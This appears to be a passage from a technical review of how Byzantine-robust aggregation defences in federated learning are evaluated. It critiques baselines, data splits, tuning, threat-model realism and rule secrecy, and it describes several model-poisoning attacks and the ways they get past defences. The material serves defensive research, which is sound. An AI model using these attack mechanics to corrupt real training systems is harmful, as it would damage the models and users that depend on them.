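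Publishing this result was good practice, but adding it to the table would penalise only ClippedClustering. Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already developed attacks tailored to Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and including those would have made the comparison more even.

Li, Ngai and Voigt later helped develop Blades, a software suite for comparing defences. The more recent ByzFL library tunes the strength of the ALIE and IPM attacks to each defence, so a defence does not pass just because the evaluator chose the wrong strength.

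Such benchmarks test every defence under the same conditions, but they only partly correct for researchers having searched longer for attacks on some defences than on others. Researchers have had years to find Krum's weaknesses, while a new defence may have a weakness that no listed attack exploits. Designers can also adjust a defence until it withstands the listed attacks. Maintainers could reduce both problems by adding attacks after a defence appears, running each new attack on all defences, and marking which attacks each defence's designer could have known about.

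A benchmark may also leave out whole classes of defences. Li and colleagues did not test defences that use redundancy, because they require extra computation, or defences that use clean data on the server, because such data are not always available. A benchmark that includes these defences needs to put them in separate categories or state how much computation and clean data every entrant may use.

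### When a ranking is possible

The safest way to rank two defences is to combine a proof for one with an attack on the other. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the bounds on κ rank the trimmed mean ahead of Krum in this way. No attack discovered later can reverse this order, although it ranks the defences by displacement, not accuracy.

Without a proof, an evaluator can rank two defences provisionally if they faced the same threat model and similar search effort, and the gap between their results is large compared with the variation between runs. A single new attack can overturn the ranking. If one adversary controlled more clients and the other knew more about the honest updates, neither adversary is stronger overall, so the evaluator cannot rank the defences without further tests.

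Even under one threat model, the ranking of defences can depend on the number of attackers, f. In the table for 15 clients, ByzShield has a smaller share of false results than a system without redundancy for up to five attackers, but a larger share for six or seven. A single score can't show this reversal, so an evaluator should plot each defence's worst-case score against f and publish the curves. A defence whose curve is higher throughout is better for every number of attackers tested.

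If the curves cross, the choice of defence depends on how many malicious clients the operator wants to withstand. An attacker who controls six clients can let one of them behave honestly, so under the strongest attack a defence should do no better against six than against five. An operator who wants protection against up to five malicious clients can therefore compare the curves at five, and also at zero to see how much each defence reduces performance when nobody attacks.

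Some defences work only up to a certain number of attackers, so their curves end early. Bulyan, for example, works for at most three attackers among 15 clients. The evaluator should show where its curve ends and leave the remaining points blank. An average that skipped those points would overstate Bulyan's performance, because they are the hardest cases.

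## Test conditions that make weak defences look strong

A test can be uninformative even when the attack is well chosen and the threat model is fair. If the model would have learned just as well under the attack without a defence, its high accuracy is not evidence that the defence works. Every test therefore needs two baselines: plain averaging without an attack, and plain averaging under the same attack.

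### What the baselines reveal

Li and colleagues report both baselines. The table shows some of their results for FedSGD with evenly split data and five Byzantine clients among 20. Clustering is their ClippedClustering rule without the clipping.

| Accuracy | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ALIE | MNIST, IPM (ε = 0.5) | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, ALIE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 97.1% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
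| Median | 96.1% | 96.1% | 90.7% | 78.8% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 96.0% | 96.0% | 88.6% | 67.5% | 10.0% |
| Clustering | 97.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 81.8% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, the median and Krum keep 96% accuracy under ALIE, but the first row shows that this is not evidence of a successful defence. On CIFAR-10, ALIE reduces plain averaging to random guessing, so Clustering's 77.5% accuracy is evidence that it resists this attack.

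When an attack barely harms plain averaging, a defence's success against it is uninformative, but a failure still reveals a weakness. The IPM attack, for example, lowers accuracy on MNIST by only 1 point with averaging but by 7 points with Krum.

A third figure, the defence's accuracy without an attack, helps separate the accuracy lost to the defence from the accuracy lost to the attack. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (α = 0.1), Krum and the median reach 10% accuracy both under ALIE and without an attack. Plain averaging reaches 81% on the same data without an attack, so the rules themselves cause the failure.

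Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences with plain averaging under eight attacks on ordinary accuracy, using two training methods and both even and uneven data. On MNIST, plain averaging had a mean accuracy of 62.4%, higher than Krum (58.4%), MultiKrum (57.2%), the trimmed mean (59.1%) and Bulyan (56.4%). On CIFAR-10, it did worse than all four. A mean over attacks makes plain averaging look safer than it is, because a single enormous vector can ruin it. Still, the baseline is needed to see how little the four rules achieved on MNIST.

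### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and recorded how each one tested its proposal. They identified six pitfalls:

| Pitfall | How common it is |
| --- | --- |
| A data set on which attacks do little harm anyway | about 30% of papers use only MNIST |
| Evenly split data | about 50% |
| A slow training method | about 40% use FedSGD |
| Only small systems | only 24% test systems with very many devices |
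| Simple attacks, such as noise or label flipping | about 40% |
| Only the overall accuracy | only 4% evaluate clients separately |

The survey's 30% figure for MNIST does not match its own list of papers, in which 35 of the 50 (70%) use MNIST and 6 (12%) use only MNIST. The 30% may be MNIST's share of all data set uses, since the 50 papers use data sets about 130 times in total, and 35 of 130 is 27%.

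The fourth pitfall concerns systems with thousands or millions of phones, only a few of which take part in each round. A defence that needs a recent history of every client, such as FLDetector, cannot work there.

These habits persist. *TinyGuard* (2026) tests its defence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against sign flipping and scaled-up gradients. It argues that established data sets allow direct comparison with earlier rules and avoid the complications of large ones. That is reasonable if plain averaging fails in the same test, but plain averaging is not among the rivals it names, which are Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients with similar updates. *FedGreed* (2025) does include plain averaging among its rivals.

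### Is MNIST robust by itself?

Khan and colleagues re-tested the trimmed mean with 20% Byzantine clients, using FedAvg and the attack by Fang and colleagues. On MNIST, their paper reports that accuracy fell by less than 1 point in one passage and from 98% to 96% in another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 50 points. They conclude that MNIST is intrinsically robust and that testing on MNIST alone would make the trimmed mean look far better than it is.

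The warning is sound, but the explanation is too simple. This comparison covers only the trimmed mean, so it cannot separate the effect of the data on the MNIST result from the effect of the rule. With the same share of attackers, Fang and colleagues had raised the trimmed mean's error rate on MNIST to 52%, but they used a linear classifier, whereas Khan and colleagues trained a neural network for many fewer rounds.

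The results for ALIE are even harder to reconcile with a fixed ranking of data sets. Li and colleagues found it harmless on MNIST and highly damaging on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ALIE lowered accuracy by 37.5 points on MNIST and by only 1.1 on CIFAR-10, averaged over defences and settings. They attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to the standard formula for the size of the shift, which gave too low a value there. How much a task resists an attack therefore depends on the images, the network, the training method and the strength of the attack. Evaluators have to measure the baselines in the exact set-up of the test rather than infer them from the data set.

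### How the data are divided

Researchers often describe their data as "non-IID", which means only that clients hold different mixtures of data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) points out that the term covers anything from slight to extreme differences, and that not every paper states the degree.

Khan and colleagues compared two ways of dividing Fashion-MNIST among clients. The method of Fang and colleagues forms one group of clients per class, sends a share b of each class's examples to its own group, and divides the rest among the other groups. With ten classes, b = 0.1 gives an even split and b = 0.9 a very uneven one. But clients within a group hold similar data, and all clients have about the same number of examples. With the Dirichlet method, the mixture of classes and the number of examples vary from client to client.

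| Accuracy of the trimmed mean | No attack | Attack by Fang and colleagues | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups, b = 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Groups, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

At the most uneven setting of each splitting method, accuracy under attack is 75% with the group split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. A harder learning task cannot explain this gap, because the Dirichlet split gives higher accuracy when there is no attack.

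Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to the spread of the honest updates. To see how spread helps the attacker, suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the 80 honest values of one parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the Byzantine clients send values below all the honest ones, the trimmed mean removes those 20 values and the 20 largest honest values, then averages the other 60. These are the lower three quarters of the honest values, and their mean is 0.42σ below the centre, so the attack shifts the result by 0.42σ. Doubling σ doubles the shift, even with the same attack and the same rule.

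Spread also makes false updates easier to hide. The comparison between the two methods is still rough, because b = 0.9 and α = 0.1 are the ends of two unrelated scales and unequal numbers of examples may account for part of the Dirichlet result.

Moderately uneven data can be enough to remove most of a defence's advantage. In the FedSGD tests by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, the median's accuracy, averaged over the attacks, fell from 92% with even data to 52% with uneven data (α = 0.5). Its lead over plain averaging shrank from 21 points to 5.

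### Slow and fast training

The paper that introduced FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, used 2,000 rounds of FedSGD to train on MNIST. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this to 96%. They conclude that fast training gives the attacker less time to do harm.

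The two results differ in more than the training method, because they come from different studies and Khan and colleagues chose the FedAvg settings carefully. In their own 2,000-round FedSGD run, accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, a slightly smaller drop.

The number of rounds can't be the whole explanation either, because one round of FedAvg moves the model much further than one round of FedSGD, and a false update can be correspondingly larger. The spread of the honest updates relative to their length also matters. If a client takes K local steps in roughly the same direction, its update grows in proportion to K, but independent noise from the batches grows only with √K. With 50 steps, the noise is about seven times smaller relative to the update. This agrees with measurements by Li and colleagues. With evenly split data and 50 local steps, honest FedAvg updates pointed in almost the same direction,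 while many pairs of FedSGD updates pointed in partly opposite directions. Under ALIE on CIFAR-10, plain averaging kept 78% accuracy with FedAvg and 10% with FedSGD.

Uneven data weaken this advantage because each client's local steps lead towards a model that suits its own data. On the very uneven CIFAR-10 split, plain averaging without an attack reached 63% with FedAvg and 81% with FedSGD. Some attacks also do more harm with FedAvg. On even CIFAR-10 data, sign flipping left plain averaging at 58% with FedSGD but at 10% with FedAvg. With FedAvg, a Byzantine client reverses the gradient at each of its 50 local steps, and the loss probably becomes steeper as the client climbs it, which would make the false update very large. Khan and colleagues' advice to prefer fast methods is therefore sensible for evenly split data, but testing with both FedAvg and FedSGD would be safer.

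FedSGD often makes a rule such as the trimmed mean look worse, but it makes defences that repair the damage look better, because slow training leaves more damage to repair. In FedRecover, the server collects exact updates from clients in some rounds and estimates them in the rest. With FedAvg, FedRecover restored full accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but so did retraining without the Byzantine clients, with the same amount of communication. In a test where FedRecover used exact updates for a fifth of the rounds, it reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of fresh training reached about 80% with the same amount of communication. Both approaches require the server to know which clients are Byzantine, so retraining is the right baseline for FedRecover. Retraining also avoids storing old updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes in one MNIST experiment.

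### Learning rate, momentum and clipping

A results table may credit an aggregation rule with an effect that comes from the training settings. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) tested several rules on CIFAR-10 and found that momentum generally helped all of them, especially against ALIE and IPM. If the noise in a client's gradients is independent from round to round, momentum reduces its standard deviation from σ to

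σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β)),

which is 0.23σ for β = 0.9. The shift in the trimmed-mean example would then fall from 0.42σ to about 0.10σ. Momentum doesn't average away lasting differences between clients' data, so the benefit is smaller when these differences dominate.

Clipping can also make a weak defence look strong. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that the good experimental results of robust rules have often relied on clipping the gradients before aggregation. They also found that a fixed clipping threshold helps against some attacks and is useless or harmful against others. To find out what the rule itself contributes, an evaluator should compare it with plain averaging that uses the same clipping and momentum. In the MNIST tests by Zhang and colleagues, clipping followed by averaging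 had a mean accuracy of 77.9%, higher than Krum, the trimmed mean and even the median (72.5%).

Copying settings from another paper can also make a test unfair, because programs compute momentum differently. Some add the full new gradient to β times the old momentum, which makes the vectors 1/(1 − β) times as long as those from a running average. With β = 0.9 they are ten times as long, so a clipping threshold that suits one version is wrong by a factor of ten for the other.

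Using the same learning rate for every method may also be unfair. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) tried 42 combinations of momentum and learning rate for its own method on uneven MNIST data under attack. The best learning rate changed with the momentum and the experiment, and the plain baseline needed smaller rates than the proposed method. Tuning each method separately is better, provided the searches are equally thorough. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy did this for ByzShield and its rivals, but they judged each schedule after 200 steps, less than a quarter of a full training run, which favours schedules that start quickly.

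Tuning with the attack present raises the same problem as picking the best round separately for each attack: it uses knowledge that the server lacks. Suppose a clipping threshold of 1 gives 85% under attack A and 40% under attack B, while a threshold of 10 gives 35% under A and 80% under B. An evaluator who tunes the threshold separately for each attack will report a worst case of 80%. A server that has to choose one of these thresholds beforehand gets at most 40%. In general, if h stands for the settings,

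maxₕ minₐ acc(Fₕ, a) ≤ minₐ maxₕ acc(Fₕ, a),

and only the left side describes something a server can do with fixed settings.

Tuning against simulated attacks is legitimate if the evaluator then fixes the settings, reveals them to the attacker and searches for new attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), which concerns networks without a central server, compares five clipping thresholds under bit flipping, label flipping and ALIE. It also gives a formula that sets the threshold from the distances between neighbours' models, which removes the need to choose one for each attack. Tuning without an attack avoids relying on advance knowledge of the attack, but may select settings that are fragile under attack. A paper should state which tuning procedure it used and apply the same search for settings to the plain average as to the defences.

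Poor tuning can also make defences look weaker than they are. According to *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), many earlier papers chose the honest clients' settings arbitrarily, which often strengthened backdoors and weakened defences. The paper's experiments cover only image classification, so they don't fully support its claim that good settings can weaken any attack.

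### Harm to particular clients and classes

Overall accuracy pools all test examples, so clients and classes with many examples dominate it. Khan and colleagues trained a model on FEMNIST with the trimmed mean and 300 clients, 60 of them Byzantine. The attack by Fang and colleagues reduced overall accuracy from 82% to 66%. Individual clients' accuracies varied widely, and under attack most were below 66%. This can happen when clients with more test examples do better than the others.

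A defence can cause such harm even without an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. *FedAA* (2024) reports the mean and variance of accuracy across honest clients, which is more informative than a pooled accuracy. The accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients would be easier to interpret than the variance.

To study class imbalance, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except class 0. They again tested the trimmed mean against the attack by Fang and colleagues.

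| Accuracy | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Unbalanced, no attack | Unbalanced, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Mean over classes | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| Class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Under attack, the model trained on unbalanced data has a mean accuracy over classes of only 27%. Its accuracy on class 0 is 64.3%, so the other nine classes must average about 23%, down from 48% without the attack. Yet by overall accuracy it seems to withstand the attack better than the model trained on balanced data, with 48% against 43%.

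The overall figures without an attack imply that the test images were unbalanced in the same way, with class 0 making up 10/19 of them. If so, a program that always answered "class 0" would score 53%, which is higher than the 48%. When classes are unbalanced, an evaluator should therefore report this trivial baseline alongside the accuracy of each class.

An attack can also damage a model's confidence scores without lowering its accuracy. When Li and colleagues ran their tailored attack on ClippedClustering with uneven MNIST data and 15% Byzantine clients, the loss rose to 100,000, the highest value they plotted, while accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so it can stay high even when the scores themselves have become useless.

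### What a stronger attack would reveal

Testing with a stronger attack fixes the problem of relying on simple attacks, and sometimes it also exposes a defence that favourable settings had protected. For example, centred clipping benefits from momentum, but the redesigned versions of ALIE and IPM in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) still got past it. A stronger attack can also remove the advantage a defence gets from a threshold tuned to the test attacks, if the attacker knows the threshold.

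Other favourable conditions limit every attack. For a rule with a proven κ, the displacement in one round is at most √κ times the standard deviation of the honest updates. If evenly split data, large batches and momentum make that deviation very small, even the strongest attack can cause only a small displacement. The defence is robust under those conditions but may not be with uneven data, and only a test in which the honest updates vary more can show whether it is.

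A stronger attack does not make up for a missing baseline or an untuned competing defence. If a competing defence uses a poor learning rate, a stronger attack may even make its disadvantage look larger.

A stronger attack may make harm to individual classes even harder to detect. In the unbalanced CIFAR-10 test, an attacker can reduce overall accuracy most by causing errors on class 0, which supplies more than half of the test images. The attack that most reduces overall accuracy may therefore spare the rare classes, while another attack severely reduces accuracy on them but leaves overall accuracy higher. To find that second attack, the evaluator has to search for the one that most reduces accuracy on the rare classes.

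## Whether the worst case is the right case to test

Most tests of Byzantine-robust rules assume an attacker that controls a fifth or more of the clients, sees every honest update, knows the aggregation rule, and coordinates all its clients. Critics object that such attackers rarely exist. If they are right, a defence that fails only against such attackers may be good enough in practice, and one that withstands them may reduce accuracy to provide protection that nobody needs.

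### The argument from production systems

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, made the first full case for this view. Two of the four authors had designed the tailored attacks in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. The other two worked at Google, whose phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients.

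They estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and modify costs about $25, so 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and keep updating its code to match an app that changes often. A team that could do all this might prefer to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker could reach a large share of phones more easily, but would probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

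Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from surveys and discussions with practitioners that an attacker who only changes training data could control at most 0.1% of clients. An attacker who alters the updates themselves, which requires breaking into the device, could control at most 0.01%. Earlier work had assumed 20 to 50%. The new limits are expert judgements, not counts of real attacks.

They then attacked plain averaging within these limits:

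| Accuracy of plain averaging | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send false updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. In one place it reports losses of 2 points from poisoned data and 10 from false updates, but elsewhere it reports about 5 and 2.

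The explanation offered for these small losses is that the server picks only 25 to 50 clients in each round, so most rounds include no Byzantine client. But Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, their attackers send enormous vectors, and a single one stops the model from learning anything further. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients Byzantine, the server picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds, and the chance that it picks at least one in 1,000 rounds is 99%. The figures for false updates therefore probably give the model's accuracy before the first attack, and the finished model may well have been useless.

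The results for robust rules are more convincing. MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding each lost at most 1 point within the practical limits. Norm-bounding is the simple version of centred clipping that caps the length of each update at τ. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points.

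### Later tests at a realistic scale

Khan and colleagues repeated the argument on a larger system. They trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with each of 342,477 users as a client and 50 clients per round. The attack by Fang and colleagues did significant damage to plain averaging when 20% of the clients were Byzantine, but that is more than 60,000 devices, and Khan and colleagues consider an attack of that size impractical. They report that the attack did no damage when fewer than 5% of clients were Byzantine, although they also give this threshold as 2% in the same passage.

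If 2% of clients are Byzantine, 64% of rounds with 50 clients include at least one, so a scarcity of attackers does not explain this result. The attack they chose did little harm at that strength, and it was the only one they ran. One enormous vector would have been a harder test. It would probably have stalled training for some time, though it might not have destroyed the model outright, because the server used the Adam optimiser, which scales each step by the size of recent updates.

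*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that only three offer robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. It therefore tested attacks on plain averaging, using image, text and tabular data. The main set-up has 100 clients, of which 1 to 10% are Byzantine, and the server picks ten at random in each round. Some clients are slow or lose their connection. Byzantine clients see one another's past updates but not those of honest clients, because an attacker that waited for the slowest honest client might miss the deadline for its own update.

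Under these conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the data set, and several that had looked consistently strong lost their effect. The measurements cover the last 10% of rounds, which avoids the problem with the best round. However, Chen, Zhao and colleagues do not let attackers scale up their updates, because they argue that scaling visibly harms the model and gives the attacker away. This limit is sensible for a backdoor attack, which has to stay hidden. An attacker who wants to ruin accuracy has less reason to avoid scaling, and plain averaging fails when scaling is allowed.

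They also give two calculations to show how much random selection limits the attacker. The first is that an attacker would need 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four Byzantine clients among the ten selected. The exact number is 69, since the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round. The second is that the chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but this is the chance for one particular client. An attacker with ten clients has at least one selected in a given round 67% of the time, and in all of five given rounds in a row 13% of the time.

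Random selection can even help the attacker. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and ten clients are selected at random each round, at least half of those selected are Byzantine in about 2.5% of rounds. No aggregation rule has a guarantee in those rounds. A test in which exactly two of the ten are Byzantine every time would never include such a round.

### A server that hides its rule

The objection concerns what attackers know as well as how many there are. A server can keep its aggregation rule secret, and *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the server gains from this secrecy.

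Suppose the server has M rules, and for each rule i there is an attack tailored to it. Let αᵢⱼ measure the damage when the attack tailored to rule i meets rule j. The paper calls these numbers robustness coefficients, but each describes one attack, whereas κ covers all inputs. If the server always uses rule j and the attacker knows it, the damage is αⱼⱼ, the largest entry for that rule. If the server instead draws rule j with probability pⱼ in each round, and the attacker knows the list and the probabilities but not the draw, the damage is

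maxᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ αᵢⱼ.

An attacker who does not know the list has to guess. If it picks attack i with probability qᵢ, the expected damage is

Σᵢ qᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ αᵢⱼ,

which is an average over attacks and so cannot exceed the maximum. Zhao and colleagues describe this as reducing the worst case from a maximum to an expectation.

The seven-client example gives a small matrix of this kind. The entries are squared displacement divided by the honest variance.

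| The Byzantine clients send | Median | Original Krum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1000 and −1000 (strongest against the median) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 7.1 and 6.05 (tailored to Krum) | 0.5 | 4.2 |

A server known to use Krum suffers damage of 4.2. If it tosses a coin between Krum and the median, an attacker who knows this sends the values 7.1 and 6.05 and does 2.4 on average. An attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random does at most 1.4. But a server that openly uses the median never suffers more than 0.5, so adding Krum makes the worst case worse. Keeping the rule secret does not help much, because sending 7.1 and 6.05 is at least as damaging as the other attack against both rules, so an attacker can choose it without knowing which rule the server uses.

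Mixing works better when the rules have different weaknesses. If each attack did damage of 4 to the rule it targets and 1 to the other, choosing between the rules by coin toss would reduce the worst-case expected damage from 4 to 2.5. This gain comes entirely from the random draw, so it would remain even if the attacker knew the list.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a condition under which the mixture still trains in the right direction on average. Suppose an attack makes some rules point backwards, so that their inner product with the honest mean is at worst −b, while the other rules keep an inner product of at least a. The server must then give these other rules a total probability above b/(a + b). If b is three times a, that is 75%. Plain averaging should not be on the list, because an attacker can make b arbitrarily large.

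Zhao and colleagues ran experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, 40 of them selected per round, and 2.5 to 10% Byzantine. The server's list of rules contained the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and MultiKrum with m = 10. The attacks by Fang and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did less damage when the server drew its rule from a hidden list than when the rule or the list was known. This also held with up to 1,000 clients and with both more and less evenly distributed data. Against noise, label flipping and ALIE, all the defences did about equally well. The gains are shown only in graphs, so it is hard to say how many points secrecy adds.

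Another version, which favours rules whose output resembles an update computed on clean data, did even better, though part of its lead may come from the clean data rather than from secrecy. The attackers who knew the list chose only among attacks tailored to a single rule. An attack designed against the whole mixture could do more damage, which would shrink the advantage of a known random draw over a known fixed rule.

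### Attackers who do not cooperate

Secrecy protects a server less if an attack works without knowledge of the rule. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed such an attack, which also needs no communication between its clients. They accept the objection that an attacker with 200,000 of a million devices could hardly keep them all in touch without being noticed. In their scenario, malware spreads to many phones and then works alone on each one. It computes an honest update from the phone's own data and adds a fixed perturbation. It chooses the perturbation's length using only the global models the server has sent so far.

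Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences on six data sets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. A server with its own clean data could limit the harm. The attacking clients are less independent than "non-collusive" suggests, because they all run the same program and receive the same global models. They agreed on a plan in advance, so they don't need to communicate afterwards.

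Wherever XFED did more damage than a better-informed attack, the better-informed attack was not the strongest one possible with its information, so the older tests had understated the worst case.

XFED still needs many infected devices. An attacker could instead create fake clients by running many simulated phones on a few computers. *PoisonedFL*, the attack that keeps its direction from round to round, relies on fake clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), which introduced the attack, tests it with one fake client for every five genuine ones, or 17% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system can keep fake clients out, and Mouri and colleagues agree that client verification makes using them risky for an attacker. For a service without such checks, there is little basis for a limit of 0.01%.

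### Why the worst case still matters

The most direct reply to the critics is that a Byzantine guarantee covers the worst case by definition. If a paper claims that its rule withstands any behaviour by up to 40% of clients, a test with 0.1% malicious clients checks a much weaker claim. The paper could make that weaker claim instead, but it would have to state it.

The defence's rule may also not stay secret. Zhao and colleagues concede that attackers could identify a fixed rule by trying different attacks and observing the results. Some rules are easy to identify, such as Krum, which returns one client's update unchanged. An attacker whose update is chosen can recognise it in the next global model. Former employees or leaked code could also reveal a rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues let the attacker know the rule and, for norm-bounding, even the threshold. They follow the cryptographer Auguste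 Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when the opponent knows how it works.

Percentages from Gboard don't apply to small systems, because an attacker's cost depends on the number of devices, not their percentage. At $25 each, 20% of a billion phones costs $5 billion, but 20% of 10,000 phones costs $50,000. In a federation of five hospitals, one hospital is 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think hospitals and banks are unlikely to send false updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their systems. They add that typical data breaches are short and involve only stealing information. But ransomware does change the systems it infects, and a hospital employee could send false updates without a breach. A software fault at one hospital can also corrupt a fifth of the updates, though it will rarely produce the most damaging update.

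Finally, attackers respond to what defenders test. If published results stop at 0.1% and the defence fails at 1%, an attacker who finds this out knows how many devices to acquire. Defenders who have measured the damage at 1% and 10% can at least estimate what a successful attack would cost and watch for attacks of that size.

### The price of caution

The critics have a good answer to all this. A defence runs in every round, whether or not anyone attacks, and some defences lower accuracy a great deal. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, uneven data and no attack:

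| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Loss against plain averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 86.6% | none |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% | none |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | none |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% | 0.4 points |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 2.0 points |
| Median | 84.2% | 2.4 points |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 points |
| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 points |

The trimmed mean may have achieved its perfect result because the server was given the correct number of attackers, zero, and so trimmed nothing. Needless trimming can make results much worse on very uneven data, as the experiment with wrong estimates of f showed.

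At the scale of a large phone app, these losses can outweigh the benefit. Norm-bounding lost less than 1 point of accuracy when up to 1% of clients were Byzantine, so under the attacks tried it would reach at least 85.6% on CIFAR-10. The median reaches only 84.2% with no attack. On this evidence, an operator who is confident that attackers control at most 1% of the clients has no reason to choose the median.

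Krum also needs more computation than norm-bounding, which only has to measure the length of each update. A production server may combine 5,000 updates in a round, and Krum would have to compare 12.5 million pairs of them. Each update has as many entries as the model has parameters.

The defence that loses less accuracy can fail when a larger share of clients are attackers, as it did when Yang and colleagues attacked it with 20% Byzantine clients. Five hospitals might reasonably accept a loss of 2 points to avoid such a failure, while Gboard's developers might not.

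### The size of the threat model and the search within it

The dispute mixes two decisions. An evaluator has to decide how strong an attacker to allow, and then whether to look for the most damaging thing that attacker could do. The critics' arguments about phones, botnets and contracts concern only the first. Published tests show that the two can vary independently:

| | Standard attacks | Attacks tailored to each defence |
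| --- | --- | --- |
| Many attackers | noise or label flipping by 20% of clients | Fang and colleagues; Shejwalkar and Houmansadr |
| Few attackers | Chen, Zhao and colleagues, on plain averaging | Shejwalkar and colleagues |

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who argue most strongly for realistic threat models, still designed new strong attacks for the few attackers they assume. In one, a Byzantine client trains its copy of the model to raise the loss, then searches for the length at which the resulting update does the most damage. In another, the client controls only its data and adjusts the number of wrongly labelled examples to suit the aggregation rule. They also criticise earlier work on defences for using very simple attacks.

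The search remains necessary because a weak attack can make an unprotected server look safe. Suppose a server averages values from 100 clients, one of them Byzantine. If the attacker uses ALIE with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.015 standard deviations, and the server appears to need no defence. Under the same modest threat model, the attacker could instead send a value 10,000 standard deviations away, which would move the average by 100 standard deviations.

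The worst case under norm-bounding is easy to calculate in this example. Suppose the honest updates are all shorter than τ. Clipping also limits the false update to length τ, so replacing it with the honest mean would change the average by at most 2τ/100, whatever the attacker sends. With 20 Byzantine clients, the limit is 20 times as large. A defence that needs little computation can therefore be sufficient when the threat model is small, but the evidence for this is a limit that holds for every attack in the model. Shifts within this limit can still add up, so an evaluator should also test the defence in a long training run against an attacker who always pushes in the same direction.
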